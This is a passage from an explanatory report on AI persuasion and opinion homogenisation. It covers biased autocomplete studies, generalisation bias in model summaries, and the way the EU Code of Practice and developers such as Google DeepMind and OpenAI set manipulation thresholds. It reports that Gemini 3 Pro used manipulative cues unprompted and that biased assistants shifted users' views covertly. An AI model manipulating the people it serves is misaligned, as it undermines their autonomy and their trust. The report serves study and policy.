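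The variety of claims increased in most model families after late 2022, which is evidence against the fear that each generation of AI narrows knowledge further. But every model made a smaller range of claims than the top 40 pages of a Google search for the topic. The best model, GPT-5, averaged an effective number of 2,621 claims, compared with 3,110 for the search pages. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers could not fully correct for the claims they had missed on the web.

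The comparison also has a weakness in the other direction, because it may overstate how varied the information is that people get from search. It treats all 40 pages as equally important, but most people who search for "democracy" will not read them all, and many will read the same one or two. A fair comparison would weight each page by how many people read it and each AI answer by how often people ask for something like it.

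Models that could draw on retrieved web pages made a much wider range of claims than those that relied on their training. This benefit depends on the pages staying varied, and Wright and colleagues warn that it could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the web. Newer models' claims were more varied than those of older models, but larger models' claims were less varied than those of smaller ones, perhaps because larger models memorise more and so repeat the most familiar material. These opposite trends make it hard to show that homogenisation is specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires.

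The average also doesn't show whose knowledge the models repeat. For five of the eight non-English-speaking or multilingual countries that the researchers could check, English-language answers matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the Wikipedia in a local language, and the reverse was true for none. A person who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the version that English speakers wrote. Retrieved pages added most for topics from the United States and a few other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US.

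### When opinions drift in one direction

Opinions can shift together without becoming less varied. Suppose support for a policy has a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale. If an assistant moves everyone 5 points towards the policy, the average rises but the standard deviation stays at 25. If it instead moves everyone a tenth of the way towards its own position, the people who disagreed with it most move furthest. The gaps between people all shrink by a tenth, so the standard deviation falls to 22.5. Only the second case is homogenisation, but a widely used assistant could cause either.

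The second case resembles what happened in two preregistered experiments on autocomplete, the feature that suggests how a sentence might continue. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social issues while an assistant offered biased suggestions. The experiments had 2,582 participants, and *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026. In a survey after the task, the views of people who had used the assistant had moved towards its position. Most of them had not noticed the bias.

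The direction of the bias did not seem to matter. The assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms but right on fracking and voting rights for convicts, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. According to the same report, the assistant's suggestions had a stronger effect on opinions than similar suggestions in a static text, so writing with the assistant may influence people in addition to reading its arguments. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, but this figure needs checking against the paper.

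The researchers also warned people about the bias, either before or after the task, but neither warning reduced the shift. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that Sterling Williams-Ceci said this surprised them, because warnings do help against misinformation. Perhaps people can reject a false claim once they know about it, but find it harder to discount reasons they have partly written themselves.

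In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, study co-author Mor Naaman calls this "the subtlest of manipulations". Under most of the definitions discussed earlier, it would be manipulation only if somebody intended the slant, as the researchers did here when they built it in. The experiment shows what a biased assistant can do, but it does not show how biased ordinary assistants are.

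Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether AI-written summaries of history could influence readers' opinions even when nobody had asked for a slant. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia text, some read GPT-4o's default summaries, and others read versions that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write with a liberal or conservative slant. All the AI versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

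| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o by default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o with a conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of deliberately liberal ones and four times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion in Kalla's experiment. However, everyone in this study read the text and answered straight afterwards, while many of Kalla's participants may never have raised the subject.

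The result is somewhat fragile. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 800 people per group, by the formula in the section on measuring a change of mind, and this experiment had roughly 480. The researchers found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each separately. That is unsurprising with smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no effect. The participants also read about only two events, although GPT-4o's summaries of many similar events had a liberal framing too.

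The comparison also does not show which text was slanted. Wikipedia may have been neutral and GPT-4o liberal, or Wikipedia may have leaned slightly conservative. In the AlphaGalileo press release *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The study did not test this, and repeated effects might also level off or fade.

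Other assistants may have different slants. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, reports that AI tilted texts in favour of gun control and against atheism. It also found a slant against abortion in the "Explain this post" feature of xAI's Grok on X, and traced it to particular design choices. In the paper's mathematical model, a slant in messages between people can grow as it spreads through a social network. But if conservatives and liberals chose assistants with different slants, their opinions could diverge instead of converging.

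### Summaries that claim too much

A summary that omits the limits of a scientific finding can mislead even if every remaining word comes from the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about particular patients into findings about patients in general, changed past-tense results to the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

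Experts had also summarised 100 of the articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which keeps doctors up to date with research. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with the experts', which means they were less than 4.85 times as likely to contain one. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for instance, about 68% of the models' would have, a little over twice the share.

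Asking for accuracy often made summaries more likely to contain broad generalisations. The table shows the percentage of summaries that contained one when the source texts were 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
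| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers may have trained models to sound helpful and confident because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer that. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they made broad generalisations, so the problem is not inherent in language models. Setting a model to produce its least random output also reduced the odds of a broad generalisation by 76%.

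The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and most of them did worse than the older ones. Developers have replaced them several times since, so today's models may not do the same. More recent evidence on a related task shows a similar pattern. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* compared AI answers with those in published reviews of medical evidence. The AI answers were easier to read but more general and less nuanced, resembling the lay summaries that leave out specific numbers.

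### When simplification goes wrong

Good and bad summaries both leave things out, so a measure that only detects omissions can't be used to tell them apart. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The researchers' method counts the change to the present tense as an overgeneralisation, but a reader deciding whether to give up coffee needs an answer about the present.

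Another original concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as "effective and safe" for them, which leaves out the dose and duration and adds a safety claim that was not in the conclusion. A doctor could make a worse decision because of this summary, yet it gets the same mark as the sentence about coffee.

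Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that not all such generalisations are bad. They assessed whether summaries were faithful to the original, not whether the evidence supported each generalisation. A summary could also pass their test and still mislead, for example by keeping the past tense and the exact number of patients but leaving out that the trial had no control group.

Measures of length or reading ease have the same limitation. Whether an omission matters depends on how the reader will use the summary. Researchers could ask doctors what they would prescribe before and after seeing the missing details, but they probably count present-tense verbs instead because it is much faster.

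The expert summaries are also a demanding comparison, because specialists wrote them for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so someone who would otherwise have read a press release might lose less by reading an AI summary, or even gain.

### Shallower learning from the same facts

Readers can also come away with a shallow understanding of a topic even when a summary leaves out nothing essential. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun argue that people learn less deeply from an AI synthesis than from a web search, because searching makes them find, compare and connect sources themselves. Their seven experiments with 10,462 participants, summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), supported this prediction even when the core facts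 were the same.

Participants then wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people rated it without knowing where it came from. The raters found the advice from people who had used AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These ratings are better evidence than participants' own impressions of how much they learned.

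If an AI summary contains the same facts as web search results, examining the summary would not reveal that people learn less deeply from it. Only tests of readers would show this, as with changes of opinion. But PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and that some of the topics did not matter much to them. A more motivated reader, such as someone with a new diagnosis, might ask a chatbot many further questions and learn more than from a search.

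### From similar answers to harm across society

Long before chatbots, millions of pupils learned from the same textbook and millions of adults watched the same evening news. To show that AI homogenises knowledge, researchers would need to know how varied people's knowledge was when they relied on those sources. Wright and colleagues provide part of that baseline for search pages, but not for what people read or remember.

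A loss of variety can also be an improvement. Suppose 90% of people know that antibiotics do not work against viruses and 10% believe that they do. The effective number of answers is 1.4, as in the example above. If an assistant corrects the 10%, the number falls to 1.0 because everyone now has the correct answer. Wright and colleagues count both true and false claims towards variety, so some of the extra variety in search results may be error. They say that researchers should consider accuracy alongside variety.

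Studies that measure quality can reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions* compared answers about food poisoning and found that chatbots scored higher than Google on some questions. The researchers attribute this to the uneven depth and reliability of web pages. Someone with food poisoning is probably better off with one good answer than with a wide range of pages.

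Uniformity becomes dangerous when the shared answer is wrong. Suppose any source has a 5% chance of getting a particular fact wrong. If pupils use 20 textbooks by independent authors, on average one book will contain the error, and a teacher who compares it with another may notice. If all the pupils use a single assistant, the expected number who learn the error is the same, but there is a 95% chance that none of them do and a 5% chance that all of them do. In practice, textbook authors copy from one another, so their errors are not fully independent. A developer can also correct an assistant much faster than a publisher can replace a book, so the danger depends on whether anyone notices the error.

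People can easily adopt such errors. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched. Independent judgements are useful partly because their errors differ, and people who all defer to the same system lose that advantage.

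Individual and collective knowledge can also move in opposite directions. Imagine 100 people who each know five different facts about their town's history, with no overlap, so that together they know 500. If an assistant taught them all the same 20 facts and they forgot the rest, each person would know four times as much, but together they would know only 20 facts. In practice, people would not forget everything else, and many might use the assistant to learn things that interest nobody else. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings as consistent with a link between language model use and greater individual exploration, along with a shift in which parts of the web get attention.

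AI may widen access most for people who had few good sources before. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 found mostly positive effects of language models on students' achievement and knowledge, although the underlying studies vary widely in method. The evidence from randomised trials in medical and nursing education is also favourable but weak. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 studies with 955 students and found that learning aids based on language models raised knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.94. A new study's result would probably fall between −0.81 and 1.88, so such an aid could substantially raise or lower students' knowledge in another course.

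## How regulators and developers set thresholds for the risk

Researchers can report that a chatbot moved opinion by ten points and leave readers to decide whether that is a lot. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a quantity it can measure beforehand, a level at which it must act, a baseline for comparison, and a way to separate the model's effect from the effects of the product around it or the person using it.

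Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend solely on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that raised support for a policy by at least 15 percentage points. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 would have crossed that threshold when compared with an unrelated video, but would have stayed well below it when compared with a campaign video.

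The risk from a model is also hard to separate from the way people use it. The same model can be more persuasive when someone tells it to use facts, and a campaign's total effect depends heavily on how many voters reply to its texts. The developer often controls neither the instruction nor the reply rate.

### The steps in the Code of Practice

Companies that have signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Harmful manipulation is one of the specified risks, so they must assess it even if nothing about the model suggests that risk.

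A signatory starts by writing scenarios in which the risk could become real. Such scenarios are easy to write for manipulation. A political party could use the model to text millions of voters, a foreign intelligence service could use it to run false accounts, or an assistant could quietly steer a minister who uses it to summarise documents. But each scenario needs a different test, because the first involves short conversations with strangers and the third involves months of influence over one well-informed person.

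The company then evaluates the model. Under the Future of Life Institute edition of the Code, evaluations must have external validity, meaning that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from real life. For persuasion, it could easily list differences such as paid participants, one short conversation and no rival campaign, but the list would not be enough to work out how far to discount the result.

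Evaluators must also elicit at least as much capability from the model as a likely misuser could, for example by changing its instructions or training it further, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The relevant figure from the 2025 British experiments would therefore be closer to the result for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions than to the average. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum period for most evaluations, and checking whether a change of opinion lasts a month would take all of that time.

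Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, a step that is hard to complete for manipulation. The Code's examples of acceptable formats include a label such as "moderate" and a table that sets a range of probabilities against a range of damage in euros. If 5,000 voters changed sides after talking to a chatbot, the damage would be hard to state in euros or any other measure. There may be none if the chatbot's arguments were accurate, but if it lied, the severity depends on how close the election was, which the developer could not have known when it tested the model. A signatory can still write "moderate", but an outsider would have trouble showing that the label was wrong.

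The company must still turn this estimate into tiers. For specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company may add other measures, such as propensity, but it may replace the tiers with a different kind of criterion only for risks outside the specified list. It must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

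Because the Code sets no baseline or number, a company could place its risk tier at 30 points above the effect of a campaign video and stay below it for years. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, which receives an unredacted copy of its framework. The public may see much less, since signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the assessment. If it isn't, the company must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again. One possible safeguard is to instruct the model to be accurate, which cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The company would have to test whether users could bypass such instructions.

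A company does not need an independent outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be any model on the market before July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

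Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, refers back to the frontier safety evaluation of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is reasonable for skills that grow steadily with size, but less safe for persuasion, where further training can matter as much as size. Models of the same size can differ in persuasiveness, and quick tests that use other models as targets are poor predictors of effects on people. A company relying on size or quick tests could therefore miss a real increase in persuasiveness.

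### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added an unusually detailed threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold is a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for the risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

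Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". The change must occur in "identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, according to a footnote.

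The company calls this level "exploratory" and the research behind it "nascent". It has not given numbers for "substantially" or "severe scale". In the same version, it introduced lower levels for significant but less than severe risks, which it applies to weapons and to models that might escape human control. It set none for manipulation, so no level covers a model that manipulates people on a smaller scale. Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's website in late July 2026.

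The company relies on an alert threshold, which a model should reach some time before it reaches the critical level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This works only if the company can predict how fast the capability grows. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company investigates and plans a response, which may include moving the threshold if it decides the critical level is still distant.

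In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind applied the threshold using much the same method as Akbulut and colleagues. The 610 UK participants either read cards or talked to a model that was told to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. The two models did not differ significantly, and the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come close to either the alert threshold or the critical level.

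The experiment was too small to compare the models precisely. The report lists 421 participants in the persuasive condition. Even if that many people had talked to each model, the experiment could have reliably detected only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more in the share who changed their beliefs, assuming the share was near half. A smaller gap could still matter in a close election.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, including when it was instructed only to help the user reach a decision. This did not count towards the threshold, because Google DeepMind bases it on harmful outcomes and treats the risk as people misusing the model. A model that manipulated users more often on its own initiative, but no more effectively, would therefore still fall below the threshold.

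Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. Covert influence, which the Code emphasises, would be hard to find this way. A separate test by the research organisation FAR.AI measured whether models would try to persuade people on extreme topics. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. Like Google DeepMind's own count of cues, this suggests that Gemini models' propensity increased while their reported status stayed at "not reached".

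Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a largest odds ratio for belief change of 3.6, compared with a baseline without AI. This is the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. An odds ratio of 3.6 could mean that 20% of the comparison group and about 47% of those who talked to the model changed their beliefs, or that only 2% and about 7% did.

Neither set of results includes the alert threshold itself, so readers cannot tell how far below it 3.6 is. Akbulut and colleagues later published a higher figure for Gemini 3 Pro, an odds ratio of 4.76 for moving strongly towards the favoured fund in their finance experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) presents that study as part of the same testing programme. The two figures come from different participants and possibly different measures, so they do not contradict each other, but without the threshold nobody outside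 the company can tell whether 4.76 would have raised the alert.

The cybersecurity results in the same report are easier to interpret, because completing a simulated attack is close to the harm itself, while changing someone's mind about a pension fund may be legitimate. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold, but it completed none of 13 more realistic attacks from start to finish, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level.

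Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the critical level. It would write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Among other factors, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Each company could reason this way correctly and release its model, and voters would still be exposed to many persuasive chatbots. Google DeepMind also recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and believes society could defend itself.

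### What other developers do

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion but dropped it. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it rated models from low to critical on four risks, including persuasion. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024. According to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, that rating covered text results that had just crossed into medium and voice results that OpenAI rated low.

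In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It planned to address the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covered risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last condition poorly, since opinions usually change slowly and another conversation can often change them back.

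That is a coherent reason to treat persuasion differently from a biological weapon. But under OpenAI's old framework, a model was rated high if its content was about as persuasive as the best that people produce, and the company could not release a model still rated above medium after safeguards. In the 2026 British experiments, AI models including GPT-5.4 were more persuasive than champion debaters. Under the old rules, OpenAI would at least have had to explain publicly why its models were not rated high. As a signatory to the Code, it still has to set tiers for harmful manipulation, but it does not have to publish them in full.

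xAI now uses the Code's name for the risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities, alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The term "dual-use" fits, because a model could use the same skill to promote vaccination or a fake cure.

Other developers left the risk out of their thresholds. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy but considered the capability too poorly understood to make a commitment about it. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covered cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has also declined to sign the Code.

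Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a much looser criterion, under which most models fell in the middle risk zone. Google DeepMind says its own models have not come near the alert threshold. The two organisations measure different things, so these findings conflict much less than they appear to.

| Rule or developer | What it measures | Baseline | Consequence of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
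| Code of Practice | Capability tiers that the provider chooses | The provider's choice | The provider must make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Changes in people's beliefs and behaviour | Cards with arguments, without AI | A safety case before outside release |
| OpenAI, until April 2025 | Persuasiveness of the model's content | Content by people | No release if the rating stays above medium |
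| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shifts in the opinions of people or other models | The target's earlier opinion | A higher risk zone |

### Is the risk specific to advanced models?

The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but critics can point out that further training made a small Llama model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a small campaign group can produce a persuasive chatbot on its own, it seems odd to make a few large developers responsible for the risk.

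This argument has limited practical effect for signatories, because they must assess every specified risk, including manipulation. They must also test how further training and better instructions could affect their own models. The argument matters more for a company that has not signed and wants to show that it complies in another way, and in disputes over what the Code's wording covers.

Within about a year, chatbots went from being no more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements to beating world-class debaters. A model as persuasive as GPT-4o from 2024 may therefore no longer match the frontier.

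There are two reasons to doubt this reply. First, AI's lead over the debaters came mostly from the length and speed of its messages, and a small model can also write long messages quickly. Second, Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, then reported the same maximum odds ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Persuasiveness may have grown less than other capabilities over these generations, though the experiments could have missed a moderate gain. Researchers could learn more by training a small open model to persuade and comparing it with the newest commercial models on the same issues.

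Whether manipulation qualifies also depends on what "specific to" means. If it means that only the most advanced models can cause the harm at all, manipulation does not qualify. Cyber-attacks would soon stop qualifying too, because models that anyone can download keep improving and would become able to carry out attacks that once needed the best model. A more workable reading is that the most advanced models can cause the harm to a degree that others cannot. Manipulation could qualify on that reading, as long as someone shows that the best models are better at it.

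The choice of baseline is therefore a legal question as well as a scientific one. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, which measures the technology's whole effect. Showing that a risk is specific to advanced models would require comparing them with older or smaller ones. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more effective than the cards but not detectably more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so whether the experiment shows an increased risk depends on the baseline.

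The drafters of the Code warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to state that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. If the Commission applied that limit strictly, persuasion by less advanced models would fall to other rules, such as election law or the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5 of the Act. Those rules apply to what a system does, regardless of the model's size.

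### The objection from freedom of expression

A limit on how persuasive a model may be seems to interfere with the free exchange of ideas, because a developer could comply by making the model argue worse. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and share information and ideas without interference by public authorities, and a free society depends on people being able to hear arguments and change their minds.

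Such a limit would affect true claims as much as false ones. A developer that had to halve a model's power to change minds might also halve its power to correct false beliefs. The easiest way to comply would be to refuse all political questions. That might do far more harm to someone who uses a chatbot to understand a referendum than to people with access to advisers and researchers, who would lose little.

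The rules could also be applied with political bias. If a developer tested only whether its model could persuade people to oppose immigration, it might weaken only one side's arguments. A government that disliked an election result could press a company to treats its opponents' case as "distortion", which the Code does not define. The drafters seem to have anticipated some of this, since signatories must consider freedom of expression and information, among other interests, when they look for further risks.

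Defenders of a threshold can answer that it restricts no citizen's speech, because the duties fall on a company that designs a product and anyone may still write a leaflet or argue on television. European law already allows some limits on powerful means of persuasion. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The majority accepted that the state could protect public debate from groups rich enough to dominate an influential medium. But that ban applied to every advertiser, regardless of how convincing the advertisement was.

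A developer can meet much of the objection by limiting how a model persuades instead of how much. It can stop the model from inventing evidence, claiming a false identity or hiding who is paying for the conversation, and still let it make a strong case with accurate facts. It can also test how persuasive the model is on each side of an issue and publish the difference. These measures protect honest argument better than a cap on persuasiveness, but they don't address the worry that whoever owns the best model could win most arguments honestly. A limit that did would have to restrict lawful and truthful persuasion, and its defenders would need much stronger evidence of effects on whole populations than they have now.

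### Harms that nobody has to assess

Others object that the Code's definition is already too narrow, because it covers only "strategic" distortion aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It would exclude a popular assistant that leans slightly to one side because of an accident in training, since nobody was targeted. It would also exclude a companion chatbot that makes a few thousand lonely people dependent on it, since they are neither a large population nor high-stakes decision-makers.

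Developers' thresholds further narrow the range of harms covered. Google DeepMind looks for severe harm in contexts identified in advance, and treats the slowness of manipulation as a reason for lighter security. OpenAI's criteria prioritise harms that are immediate or irreversible. Each choice makes sense for a framework about catastrophes, but together they allow a company to follow its rules carefully without ever checking whether its model is gradually making people's opinions more uniform.

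The Code's reporting rules would not catch this either. Signatories must report serious incidents, for example within 15 days of learning that their model led to serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A slow shift in what millions of people believe does not happen on a particular date and has no identifiable victim to report it.

A threshold before release is only one way to deal with a risk. Nobody knows what level of homogenisation should stop a release, and it would be unreasonable to make model developers responsible for every change in public opinion. But the Code requires signatories to monitor models after release, and it lets them use criteria other than capability tiers for risks outside the specified list. A developer could let independent researchers compare samples of its assistant's answers to political questions each year, with users'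 identities removed. If the answers became more slanted or more alike, the developer would see the trend even if no single answer was objectionable on its own.

Signatories also accept a precautionary principle, under which they should consider current adoption rates when identifying risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This is a reason to study slow harms from widely used assistants, but it does not settle whether those harms meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

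### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early October 2026, there is no known enforcement case about harmful manipulation, and no known guidance that sets a number or baseline for it. Two months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of one is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

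The Commission could make the category more precise without rewriting the Code, because signatories have agreed to read it together with any guidance from the AI Office. The Office could, for instance, ask every provider to report its model's effect against the same three baselines: no persuasion, an ordinary campaign advertisement and an older model. Regulators could then compare companies' results, and a company could no longer stay below its threshold by choosing a convenient baseline, though this would not establish how much persuasion is too much.
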